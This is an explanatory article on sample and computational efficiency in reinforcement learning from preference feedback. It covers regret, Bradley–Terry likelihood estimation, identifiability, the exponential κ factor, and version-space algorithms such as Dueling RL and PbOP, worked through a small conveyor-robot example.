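# Computational tractability of sample-efficient reinforcement learning from preference feedback

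## Learning from comparisons, and what "efficient" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts step by step in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. In the standard form, the agent receives a numerical reward after every step. In preference-based reinforcement learning, also commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person instead picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, and the agent learns how to behave from many such choices. Researchers have used the method in robotics, and developers of large language models use it to fine-tune them.

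The reasons for preferring comparisons are mostly practical. Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that, in text generation, rating each token is hard and asking people which of two texts they prefer is more realistic. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) write in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* that comparisons are often more reliable than ratings, even if each one carries less information. But human answers cost money. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained on such feedback, used only about 30,000 instances of it, a tiny amount next to the internet-scale text used to train its base model. Theorists have therefore looked for algorithms that provably need few comparisons. They have found several, but many contain a step that no one knows how to carry out in reasonable time, even in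 very small environments.

### A small environment

The usual mathematical model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states, A actions, a horizon H (the number of steps in one episode), transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) of moving to state s' after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP is tabular when its states and actions are few enough to list in a table.

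For example, a robot might move parcels along a conveyor line that is either clear or jammed. The robot can work fast or slow, and each episode starts with a clear line and lasts three steps, so S = 2, A = 2 and H = 3.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | fast | 1 | clear or jammed, with probability ½ each |
| clear | slow | 0.6 | clear |
| jammed | fast | 0 | jammed |
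| jammed | slow | 0 | clear |

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions that can depend on both the step and the state, so a deterministic policy assigns one action to each combination of the two. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions. The reward r(τ) of a trajectory is the sum of its per-step rewards, and the value V(π) is the average of r(τ) over the random transitions. A robot that always works slowly earns 0.6 three times, so its value is 1.8. A robot that always works fast earns 3 with probability ¼, 2 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ½, so its value is 1.75.

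We can also get the same numbers from the policy's occupancy measure, and much of the later analysis depends on this method. The occupancy measure gives, for every step, the probability of being in state s and taking action a. Under the always-fast policy, the line is clear with probability 1 at the first step, ½ at the second and ¼ at the third. Over the three steps, the robot therefore works fast on a clear line 1.75 times on average and on a jammed line 1.25 times, whatever the rewards are.

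Feature expectations generalise the idea to environments too large for a table. Suppose that each state-action pair has a known feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries, and that the reward is linear in it: r(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩ for some unknown vector θ. Let φ(τ) be the sum of the feature vectors along a trajectory, and φ(π) its average under policy π. Then

V(π) = ⟨θ, φ(π)⟩,

the form in which Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it (for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon). All that the policy contributes is in φ(π), and all that the human evaluator wants is in θ. A tabular MDP fits this form with d = SA: each state-action pair gets its own coordinate, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. For the conveyor, in the order of the table above, θ = (1, 0.6, 0, 0). The always-fast policy has φ(π) = (1.75, 0, 1.25, 0)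 and the always-slow policy has φ(π) = (0, 3, 0, 0), and the inner products are again 1.75 and 1.8.

### One round of comparison

In each round t, the learner uses everything it has seen so far to pick two policies, π and π', and runs each for one episode, producing trajectories τ and τ'. It sees the states and actions in both but no rewards. If it then requests a comparison, it receives a single bit indicating which trajectory the evaluator prefers. In Wu and Sun's version, the learner can skip the comparison, which makes sense when the answer is predictable.

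The answers are noisy. Most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring τ depends on the difference in rewards through the logistic function:

Pr(τ beats τ') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(τ) − r(τ')))).

Equal rewards give a probability of ½. On the conveyor, a lucky fast run worth 3 beats a slow run worth 1.8 with probability 0.77, and an unlucky fast run worth 1 beats the same slow run with probability 0.31. The curve flattens for large differences in reward, so an answer gives little information about the size of the difference. A constant κ measures this effect.

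Noise in the answers is useful because without it, comparisons would show which trajectory has the higher reward but not by how much. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give an example. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first policy has ten times the value of the second, but an evaluator who always picks the trajectory with the higher reward will favour the first policy only one time in ten. Xu and colleagues also prove that with noiseless comparisons, three policies can beat one another in a cycle, so none is the winner.

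Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first policy in their example wins about 52% of the time, so the better policy wins more often. But if all rewards were a hundred times larger, the comparisons would be nearly noiseless again and the first policy would win only about 34% of the time. Counting wins between policies is therefore a poor guide to their value without a further assumption, such as Xu and colleagues' requirement that the winning probability grow with the difference in value. It is more common to estimate θ from the individual trajectories and compute values from the estimate.

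Even where the count gives the right answer, it can be slow. A trajectory from the always-fast policy beats one from the always-slow policy with probability 0.485. Telling this apart from a coin toss with any confidence would take more than four thousand comparisons.

### What counts as success, and what it costs

The best policy for the conveyor is to work fast, then slow, then fast, whatever the state of the line. It has value 2.3. Write V* for the value of the best policy in general. One measure of success is the regret, the total shortfall over T rounds of all the policies that the learner ran:

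Regret(T) = Σ (2V* − V(π_t) − V(π'_t)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Some papers, including those by Pavlovic et al. and Schlaginhaufen et al., divide this by two. A learner that ran the always-fast and always-slow policies against each other forever would lose 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05 per round, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. Sublinear regret, such as regret proportional to √T, means the average loss per round goes to zero as T grows.

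Regret is a suitable measure when bad behaviour during learning does harm. If only the final policy matters, the natural goal is to output a policy π̂ that is ε-optimal, meaning V* − V(π̂) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

A regret bound yields such a policy if the learner picks one of its past policies at random, because the expected shortfall of that policy is the average regret. For tabular MDPs with ordinary numerical rewards, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives an optimal regret over K episodes of about √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by K and setting the result equal to ε gives about SAH³/ε² episodes, which is a benchmark for what comparisons can achieve. The conversion does not work in the other direction, since a learner may find a good final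 policy by deliberately running bad ones to gather information, and its regret can then be linear in K.

Three costs matter in all this.

- Episodes. Each round uses two of them, so T rounds take 2TH steps in the environment.
- Comparisons, at most one per round. Xu and colleagues count these separately from the steps because people have to supply them, which is often the more expensive part.
- Computing time, including the time spent on deciding which policies to run next.

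Wu and Sun distinguish statistical, query and computational efficiency. Most theorems in the field are about the first two, which concern information. For example, Xu and colleagues note that known lower bounds carry over to preferences, so when the total reward in an episode is at most 1, any method needs on the order of SA/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Such bounds don't account for computation, because they assume the learner can perform any calculation instantly.

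### Polynomial time

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of elementary operations it performs is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a tabular MDP, the relevant sizes are S, A, H and the inverse accuracy 1/ε. With linear features, the number of states may be infinite, so the running time must not depend on S and should be polynomial in d, A, H and 1/ε. For regret guarantees, the number of rounds T replaces 1/ε. The exact power matters in practice, and an H⁶ running time can be slow, but the theoretical distinction is between powers of these quantities and exponentials such as 2^H.

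Planning, the task of finding the best policy when the transitions and rewards are known, shows how much the difference can matter. The obvious method is to compute the value of every deterministic policy and keep the best. A policy chooses one of A actions for each of the SH combinations of state and step, so there are A^(SH) policies. The conveyor has 2⁶ = 64, which is manageable. A toy problem with ten states, four actions and twenty steps has 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, which is too many for any computer to list. A method that examines every pair of policies, a natural approach when learning from comparisons, would have to consider the square of this number.

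Value iteration avoids the list by working backwards from the last step. Let Q_h(s, a) be the reward from taking action a in state s at step h and acting optimally afterwards. At the last step this is just r(s, a). At earlier steps it is

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s' | s, a) · max Q_{h+1}(s', a'),

where the sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over actions a'. For the conveyor this gives the following.

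| Step | clear, fast | clear, slow | jammed, fast | jammed, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 + ½·1 + ½·0 = 1.5 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 + ½·1.6 + ½·1 = 2.3 | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 |

The best action in each state is the one with the larger entry. At step 2 going slowly is better, because a jam would make the robot lose its last full reward. That reason doesn't apply at step 3, because no rewards follow it. The table has SAH entries and each requires a sum over at most S next states, so the calculation takes about S²AH operations. For the toy problem with 10¹²⁰ policies, that is 8,000 multiplications.

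The method works because the reward is additive. Once the robot stands in front of a jammed line at step 2, its best next action does not depend on how it got there, and a single number per state summarises the whole future. Planning can also be written as a linear program, because value is linear in the occupancy measure and the occupancy measures of all policies, including randomised ones, are exactly the non-negative numbers that satisfy a short list of linear conditions. These conditions require the probability of being in a state to equal the probability flowing into it from the step before. Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun state this result for the discounted case in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. Standard solvers handle linear programs in polynomial time. Both methods need an objective that is a sum over steps.

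They also need the rewards, which a learner with only comparisons does not have. Xu and colleagues explain that value iteration cannot run on preferences directly, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the Q-values. This ambiguity does not affect planning, because over a fixed number of steps the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. A learner can plan with an estimate of θ. It is harder to choose which policies to run so that the estimate becomes accurate where it needs to be, and this step tends to bring back the exponential lists.

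Algorithms that search over every policy recur partly because they need little data. The number of samples needed to choose well among finitely many candidates typically grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 4²⁰⁰ policies, or about 10¹²⁰, the natural logarithm is only about 277. An algorithm can therefore consider all of them and still provably need only a modest number of comparisons, but if implemented literally, it would never finish its first round.

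### NP-hardness and oracles

When a step has no known fast method, it helps to know whether one could exist. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An example is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. Almost all researchers in the field believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, which is equivalent to P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue long considered a "warmup" for P ≠ NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The original question remains open and, according to the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade, still calls for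 new mathematical methods (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Every statement below that something is impossible in polynomial time because it is NP-hard therefore assumes P ≠ NP.

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case as problems grow, so brute force can still solve the conveyor, which has only 64 policies. A hard step inside one algorithm also does not show that the task itself is hard, because a different algorithm may not need that step. In planning, for example, checking every policy takes exponential time, but value iteration finds the best policy without checking them all.

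Theorists often set computation aside by assuming an oracle, a subroutine that solves some subproblem on request, and counting only the calls to it. How strong an assumption this is depends on the oracle. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume a planning oracle that, for any reward vector θ, returns in polynomial time and with high probability a policy within ε of the best one for θ. Algorithms that do this exist for tabular MDPs and for linear MDPs, whose transitions and rewards are both linear in known features. In larger applications, practitioners use methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a neural-network policy in small steps. These methods get good results but lack the guarantee. Other papers assume an oracle that searches over pairs of policies for the most informative comparison. Wu and Sun find it unclear how anyone would implement this second kind of oracle,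 even in a tabular MDP.

In 2023, Wu and Sun wrote that algorithms with sublinear regret existed but were "computationally intractable even for simplified models such as tabular Markov Decision Processes". *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes an earlier algorithm as infeasible because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the state space. Pavlovic and colleagues repeated the general verdict in May 2026, with Wu and Sun's algorithm as the first exception. In this literature, "intractable" sometimes means that a step is provably NP-hard, and sometimes only that the researchers know of no way to do it short of enumeration.

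The complaint is serious because it applies even to tabular MDPs, which are the easy case when rewards are numerical. Value iteration then takes a fraction of a second, and the optimal regret is known. If learning from comparisons were intractable even here, the theory would be of little use to people who train real systems, and Wu and Sun say as much about the algorithms they reviewed. They asked whether a single algorithm could have low regret, make few queries and run in polynomial time.

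## Estimating a reward from compared trajectories

An algorithm of the kind Wu and Sun asked for must estimate the reward from noisy answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards, this is logistic regression, which runs in polynomial time. It can still need a very large amount of data, and the computation becomes harder when the evaluator follows a different model.

### Maximum likelihood

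For the k-th comparison, let x_k = φ(τ_k) − φ(τ'_k) be the difference between the feature vectors of the two trajectories. Let y_k be 1 if the evaluator preferred τ_k and 0 otherwise, and write σ for the logistic function. The model gives the answer y_k = 1 probability σ(⟨θ, x_k⟩). The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the vector that makes the observed answers most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the negative log-likelihood

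L(θ) = −Σ [ y_k log σ(⟨θ, x_k⟩) + (1 − y_k) log σ(−⟨θ, x_k⟩) ].

Each answer adds a penalty that is close to zero if θ made the answer likely and large if θ made it unlikely.

Suppose the conveyor robot's evaluator compares a lucky run of three fast steps with a run of three slow steps 100 times, and prefers the fast run 77 times. Here x = (3, −3, 0, 0), so the answers depend only on θ₁ − θ₂, and L is smallest where σ(3(θ₁ − θ₂)) = 0.77. This gives θ₁ − θ₂ ≈ 0.40, which matches the true difference in reward, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

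The calculation stays easy with many features because L is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in the wrong place. To check convexity, note that −log σ(z) has second derivative σ'(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is positive, and −log σ(−z) has the same one. Since ⟨θ, x_k⟩ is linear in θ, the matrix of second derivatives of L is

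∇²L(θ) = Σ σ'(⟨θ, x_k⟩) x_k x_kᵀ.

Each term is a positive multiple of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so the sum has no negative eigenvalues either. Wu and Sun point out that any convex programming method can be used, such as projected gradient ascent on the likelihood.

They restrict θ to a ball ‖θ‖ ≤ B, as do Schlaginhaufen and colleagues. Without this restriction, the likelihood may have no maximum. If the evaluator had preferred the fast run in all five comparisons, for example, the likelihood would keep rising as θ₁ − θ₂ went to infinity. A ball is convex, so the problem remains convex.

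### The confidence ellipsoid

A learner also needs to know how wrong θ̂ might be. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true parameter θ* satisfies the following in all rounds t simultaneously:

‖θ* − θ̂_t‖²_V ≤ β_t², where β_t² = O(κ [log(1/δ) + d log(t/d)] + λ).

The norm is ‖z‖²_V = zᵀVz, and V = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ is the design matrix, with the sum running over the comparisons made before round t. The inequality describes an ellipsoid centred on θ̂_t. Its terms have these roles:

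- V records which directions the comparisons have tested. The ellipsoid is thin in directions where V is large.
- λ is a positive constant that makes V invertible before there are any data.
- d log(t/d) is the cost of fitting d unknown numbers, and it grows only slowly with the number of rounds.
- log(1/δ) is the cost of a smaller failure probability.
- κ is the largest value of 1/σ'(z) over the reward differences that the model allows.

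κ comes in through the curvature of L. The proof starts from a bound on how much worse θ* can fit the data than θ̂ does. Where L is steeply curved, a small gap in fit means that the two vectors are close. Where it is nearly flat, they can be far apart and still fit almost equally well. The curvature is at least 1/κ times Σ x_s x_sᵀ, so the squared distance can be about κ times the gap in fit.

In the conveyor example with λ = 1, the 100 comparisons raise V from 1 to 1,801 in the direction of (1, −1, 0, 0), so the ellipsoid's half-width in that direction is β/42. The half-width is still β in every perpendicular direction, because the comparisons provided no information about those directions.

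For any two policies π and π', the ellipsoid implies

|⟨θ* − θ̂_t, φ(π) − φ(π')⟩| ≤ β_t ‖φ(π) − φ(π')‖ in the norm of V⁻¹.

The left side is the error in the estimated difference between their values, and the norm on the right is the pair bonus. Exploration algorithms use this bound to decide what to compare next, and algorithms that work from fixed data use it to avoid policies whose value is uncertain. Evaluating the bound for one given pair takes little computation, because V is a d × d matrix and updating its inverse after each new comparison takes about d² operations.

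A more refined ellipsoid would replace V with the second derivatives of L. This would remove a factor of √κ from the radius, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that the factor reappears in the regret bound. They keep V because it is easier to update.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Some features of the reward remain unknown however many answers the learner collects, such as the constant shift that Xu and colleagues pointed out. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) makes the same point for rewards of any form, including those that do not split into steps.

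For the conveyor, the invisible direction is (1, 1, 1, 1), which adds the same constant to every reward. Every trajectory has three steps, so the entries of every feature difference sum to zero, and the ellipsoid never shrinks in this direction. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but the constant matters when lengths can vary. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that in tasks that end on success or failure, two rewards that differ by a constant can produce identical preferences but have different optimal policies. For example, a robot that loses 1 per step in a maze should leave quickly, but if we add 2 to the reward for every step, it should stay as long as it can.

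A trajectory's total reward may also not determine the reward at each step. In Wu and Sun's example, a two-step trajectory with total reward 1 could have rewards (1, 0) or (½, ½). This is a problem for algorithms such as UCBVI, a standard method for numerical rewards, which need to observe a reward at every step. A learner with comparisons doesn't observe these rewards, and its uncertainty is about whole trajectories.

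*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with unlimited data and Bradley–Terry noise, comparisons of full trajectories determine the reward up to exactly two kinds of change. The first is any change to the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. The second is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, equal across all starting states, and adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s' (with discounting, γΦ(s') − Φ(s)). The intermediate terms cancel along a trajectory.

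In the two-step case, we can set Φ = −½ at the middle state and 0 at the start and end. The first reward changes from 1 to 1 − ½ = ½, and the second from 0 to 0 + ½ = ½. Every action at the middle state gains the same ½, so the best action there stays the same. Potential shaping preserves optimal policies in general, so a planner can use either split of the reward. If the learner added ½ to only one of the actions at the middle state, trajectories using that action would gain total reward relative to the others, and enough comparisons would reveal the mistake.

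Comparing fragments of trajectories, which can start anywhere and differ in length, removes most of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons leave only the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined. In the two-step case, comparing the first step on its own with an empty fragment would distinguish a reward of 1 from ½, although this is a strange question to ask a person.

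### How κ grows with the rewards

The slope of the logistic function is σ'(z) = 1/(2 + exp(z) + exp(−z)). If per-step rewards lie between 0 and 1, two trajectories can differ by at most H in total reward, which gives Wu and Sun's formula

κ = 2 + exp(H) + exp(−H).

| H | κ | √κ | Probability that a trajectory worth H beats one worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.09 | 2.26 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 22.1 | 4.70 | 0.95 |
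| 10 | 22,028 | 148 | 0.99995 |

A guarantee that requires a number of comparisons proportional to κ/ε² is polynomial in κ but exponential in H. Going from H = 1 to H = 10 multiplies the requirement by more than 4,300, because evaluators rarely prefer a trajectory whose reward is much lower. A trajectory that is better by 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one that is better by 9 loses about once in 8,100. To distinguish a difference of 10 from a difference of 9, a learner needs enough comparisons to observe these rare losses.

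This increases both the data and the computation required. Minimising L takes time polynomial in the number of comparisons, so if that number is exponential in H, the total running time is too. In this literature, "polynomial time" often means polynomial in κ.

Rescaling rewards removes the exponential dependence on H only if we also assume a noisier evaluator. If the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and 1 and the link function is still σ, then κ is 5.09 for any H, but the evaluator prefers a perfect trajectory to a worthless one only 73% of the time. If we only change the units, dividing rewards by 10 while the evaluator behaves as before, the link function becomes σ(10z). For H = 10, κ then falls to about 2,203, but it still grows exponentially with H, and the target accuracy ε must also shrink by a factor of ten.

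κ also depends on what the learner assumes. It is a maximum over all parameters in the permitted ball, including ones far from the truth. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) notes that it can grow exponentially with the size of this ball, so a cautious choice of B can make a guarantee much weaker even if the true rewards are small.

### Attempts to remove the exponential

Researchers first reduced the role of κ in logistic bandits, one-step problems in which each action succeeds or fails with a probability given by the logistic function. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) lowered the regret from about κd√T to d√(κT) with one algorithm, and to d√T + κ log T with a second, so that κ no longer multiplies the main term. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020) then obtained d√(T/κ) in the most favourable cases,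 with a matching lower bound. This regret shrinks as κ grows only because regret in these problems measures lost probability of success. Two actions with underlying scores of 9 and 10 both succeed almost always, so choosing the worse one adds less than 0.0001 to the regret. The same choice adds 1 in preference-based learning, where regret is measured in the scores themselves.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) address this difference in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. They study a language model that gives one response to each prompt, with rewards in a range of width R_max. A large range is realistic because a correct answer to a factual question should beat a wrong one nearly every time. Their subroutine minimises preference regret, the shortfall in the probability of beating a fixed opponent. This regret has no exponential factor. It grows as √(dT),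 up to logarithmic factors and a term from the penalty for departing from the initial model.

A policy can have low preference regret against a weak opponent and still earn much less reward than the best policy, for the same reason as in the bandit. But Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, its reward shortfall is at most 20R_max times its preference shortfall. They therefore start with the initial model as the opponent, train a policy that beats it almost as often as the best policy would, and make that policy the next opponent. Each stage raises the reward by at least a constant amount until the opponent is good enough, so about R_max stages suffice. The final policy is ε-optimal in actual reward after about dR_max⁷/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

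This settles an open question, but at R_max = 10, R_max^7 is ten million, while exp(R_max) is about 22,000. Leaving constants aside, the polynomial becomes smaller only when R_max exceeds about 21. The proof also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and Chen and colleagues leave problems with several steps to future work. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a regret bound that is polynomial in all model parameters, again for a bandit. The bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) for a positive parameter β, which is faster than √T.

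Using preference regret does not always remove the exponential factor either. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also uses preference regret, but its exploration bonus is based on a confidence interval for reward differences. The width of this interval contains a factor that grows like exp(S), where S is the assumed bound on the size of θ*.

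### When the likelihood is not convex

Convexity depends on the link function. Wu and Sun allow any increasing link function with suitably bounded slope, and they note that the likelihood may then lack a single, easily found peak. For example, if an evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry model 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random, the probability of preferring τ is 0.05 + 0.9σ(z). Every answer then has probability at least 0.05, so no penalty exceeds log 20 ≈ 3.0. A penalty that rises and then levels off is not convex, and a sum of such penalties can have several local minima. A downhill search is therefore no longer guaranteed to find the best estimate, though this does not make the problem NP-hard. Some other links, such as the linear link (z + 1)/2, keep the problem convex.

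Convexity also fails when evaluators judge several objectives at once. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator choose among four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. For example, a fast car journey might be incomparable with a slower but safer one. They require "better" to be the most likely answer when one trajectory is far ahead on every objective, "equivalent" when the two are equal, and "incomparable" when each is far ahead on at least one objective. They prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a negative log-likelihood that is convex for all four answers.

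The "incomparable" answer makes the penalty nonconvex. That answer should be likely when the first journey is much faster and much less safe than the second, or much slower and much safer. Midway between these extremes, the journeys are equal and "equivalent" should be more likely. The penalty for "incomparable" therefore tends to be low at both extremes and higher in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function.

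Drago and colleagues propose a model in which the other three answers do have convex penalties. They measure error by how well the learned model predicts answers, and bound it at any local minimum by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as 1/√N with N comparisons. The second is proportional to the probability of an "incomparable" answer, and more data do not reduce it. Even perfect predictions would not identify the separate objectives. With two objectives, the learner cannot tell which is which or how strongly they conflict, and with three or more there are infinitely many further possibilities. Perfect predictions would still identify the sum of the objectives, so a policy that maximises the learned sum would also maximise the true one.

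For two objectives, Drago and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the global minimum. The penalty for an "incomparable" answer contains the absolute value of the difference between the objectives, and the problem becomes convex once we fix the sign of that difference for every such answer. The possible sign patterns divide the parameter space into regions, and the algorithm solves one convex problem in each. The number of regions is polynomial in N if the number of features is fixed, but the exponent can grow with the number of features, and a tabular MDP has SA features. The method does not extend directly to three or more objectives, and they leave that case open.

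## Algorithms that keep every policy not yet ruled out

The confidence ellipsoid measures how uncertain the difference in value between two policies is, but the learner still has to choose which two to run. If it runs the best policy under its current estimate twice, the trajectories will tend to be similar and it will learn little from the answer. Comparing two very different policies is more informative, but one of them may already look bad. One family of algorithms, also called policy elimination, addresses this by keeping a version space, here the set of all policies that the data have not ruled out, and running the two whose comparison is most uncertain. These algorithms need close to the smallest possible amount of data, but nobody knows how to run them in polynomial time.

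### Dueling RL

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) use the Bradley–Terry model with a reward ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩ that is linear in known trajectory features. These features need not be sums over steps. For example, one feature could record whether the conveyor ever jammed, and the reward could penalize it. In a long episode, a robot that has already jammed the line can then work fast because it has no penalty left to avoid, while a robot that has not jammed it should be more careful, even if the line is now clear for both. The best policy can therefore depend on the whole history, and Pacchiano and colleagues measure regret against the best history-dependent policy.

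We first assume the learner knows the transition probabilities, so it can compute φ(π) for any policy it can write down. Each round then has four steps.

1. Estimate θ̂ from all past answers by regularised maximum likelihood, and project the result back into the permitted ball ‖θ‖ ≤ W if necessary.
2. Form the set Π_t of surviving policies. A policy π survives if, for every rival policy ρ,
   ⟨θ̂, φ(π) − φ(ρ)⟩ + γ_t ‖φ(π) − φ(ρ)‖ ≥ 0.
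3. Choose the two policies in Π_t with the largest pair bonus ‖φ(π) − φ(π')‖.
4. Run both, ask for a comparison, and update the design matrix.

Both norms use the inverse of the design matrix. The first term of the test is the estimated lead of π over its rival, and the second is a margin for error. The algorithm removes a policy only if some rival's estimated lead over it exceeds the margin. It repeats the test from scratch every round, so a removed policy can return if the estimate changes.

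On the conveyor, the best policy is worth 0.55 more than the always-fast one. Suppose the estimate is exactly right, the design matrix starts as the identity, and every round so far has compared these two policies. With γ = 3, the algorithm rules out the always-fast policy after 30 rounds, when the margin falls below that gap. The published algorithm uses a far larger γ, about 1,600 for ten million rounds and a failure probability of 5%, and the same elimination then takes nearly nine million rounds. Constants like these come from worst-case proofs, and the theory is mainly about how regret grows with T and d.

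The regret bound comes from comparing the two policies the algorithm runs with the best policy π*. With high probability π* always stays in the set, because no other policy is truly better and the margin covers the estimation error. Both policies passed the test against π*, so π*'s estimated lead over each is at most γ_t times their pair bonus, and its true lead is at most twice that. Since π* is in the set and the algorithm chose the pair with the largest bonus, the bonus between π* and either policy is at most that of the chosen pair. Each policy's shortfall is therefore at most 2γ_t times the chosen pair's bonus.

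These bonuses cannot stay large, because each round adds the tested direction to the design matrix. If B bounds the length of the feature vectors, the squared bonuses sum to at most 2d log(1 + TB/d) over T rounds, so the bonuses sum to at most about √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. The margin γ_t grows like κ√d, so the total regret is of order κd√T. This bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, and its growth in d and T matches a known lower bound for linear bandits. Its dependence on κ can be improved, because Schlaginhaufen and colleagues later proved a radius for the ellipsoid that grows only as √κ, which is smaller by a factor of 148 for H = 10.

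The proof needs an extra step because the answers depend on the two trajectories that occurred, while the regret depends on the average features of the two policies. For example, the policy of always working fast has average features (1.75, 0, 1.25, 0), but a lucky run has features (3, 0, 0, 0). The algorithm builds its design matrix from the averages. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this matrix is at most twice the one built from the real trajectories, plus a multiple of the identity that grows only logarithmically with T.

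When the transitions are unknown, the learner estimates them by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. It then gives every state-action pair a bonus that shrinks as 1/√N after N visits, an idea that Pacchiano and colleagues take from earlier work on learning from one label per episode. The sum of these bonuses along a policy's trajectories, averaged under the estimated transitions, measures how much the policy relies on poorly explored parts of the environment. The survival test adds this quantity for both policies to the margin, and the choice of pair adds it to the pair bonus. The regret becomes

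κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^{3/2} S√(AdT),

up to logarithmic factors. The last two terms are the price of learning the transitions.

### PbOP and general preference functions

Dueling RL assumes a reward that is linear in known features, and its second version needs a table of states. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions with an algorithm called Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), which doesn't require a reward. The evaluator prefers trajectory τ to τ' with probability T(τ, τ'). The learner is given only a class of functions that contains T and a class of possible transition models. The main assumption is that some policy π* wins at least half the time against every other policy, which excludes cycles in which every policy loses to another.

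Regret is now the shortfall in winning probability, summed over both policies in each of K rounds:

Regret(K) = Σ [ T(π*, π_k) − ½ + T(π*, π'_k) − ½ ].

This is a form of preference regret. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, for small rewards (B and W at most 1), preference regret and value regret differ by at most a constant factor. For this proof, they define the probability that one policy beats another as the logistic function of their difference in value, rather than as an average over pairs of trajectories.

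**Estimating preferences.** PbOP fits the preference function by least squares, choosing the function in the class whose predictions have the smallest total squared distance from the answers of 0 or 1. Call it T̂. The confidence set contains every function f in the class for which

Σ (T̂(τ, τ') − f(τ, τ'))² ≤ β,

where the sum runs over the pairs of trajectories compared so far. The constant β grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. For an infinite class, "size" means the number of functions needed to approximate all of them to within 1/K. If the class has 1,000 functions and all 10,000 comparisons so far were of the same pair of trajectories, then β is about 158 for a 5% failure probability, and every function in the set is within √(158/10,000) ≈ 0.13 of T̂ at that pair.

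**Estimating transitions.** Chen and colleagues use value-targeted regression, in which the learner predicts the average of some function V of the next state instead of estimating every transition probability directly. With numerical rewards, the natural choice for V is the current estimate of future reward. With comparisons, no such estimate exists, so PbOP chooses the V, with values between 0 and 1, whose predicted average varies most across the remaining transition models. Suppose the conveyor's remaining models put the probability of a jam after fast work anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. PbOP can then set V to 1 for a jammed line and 0 for a clear one, which makes the predicted averages differ by up to 0.2.

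The bonus for a pair of trajectories is the width of the confidence set at that pair, which is the largest difference between the predictions of any two functions in the set. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, this width is at most 0.25. The bonus for a state-action pair is the disagreement between transition models just described, and a trajectory's transition bonus is the sum of these bonuses over its steps. For linear functions, these widths serve the same purpose as the norm in Dueling RL.

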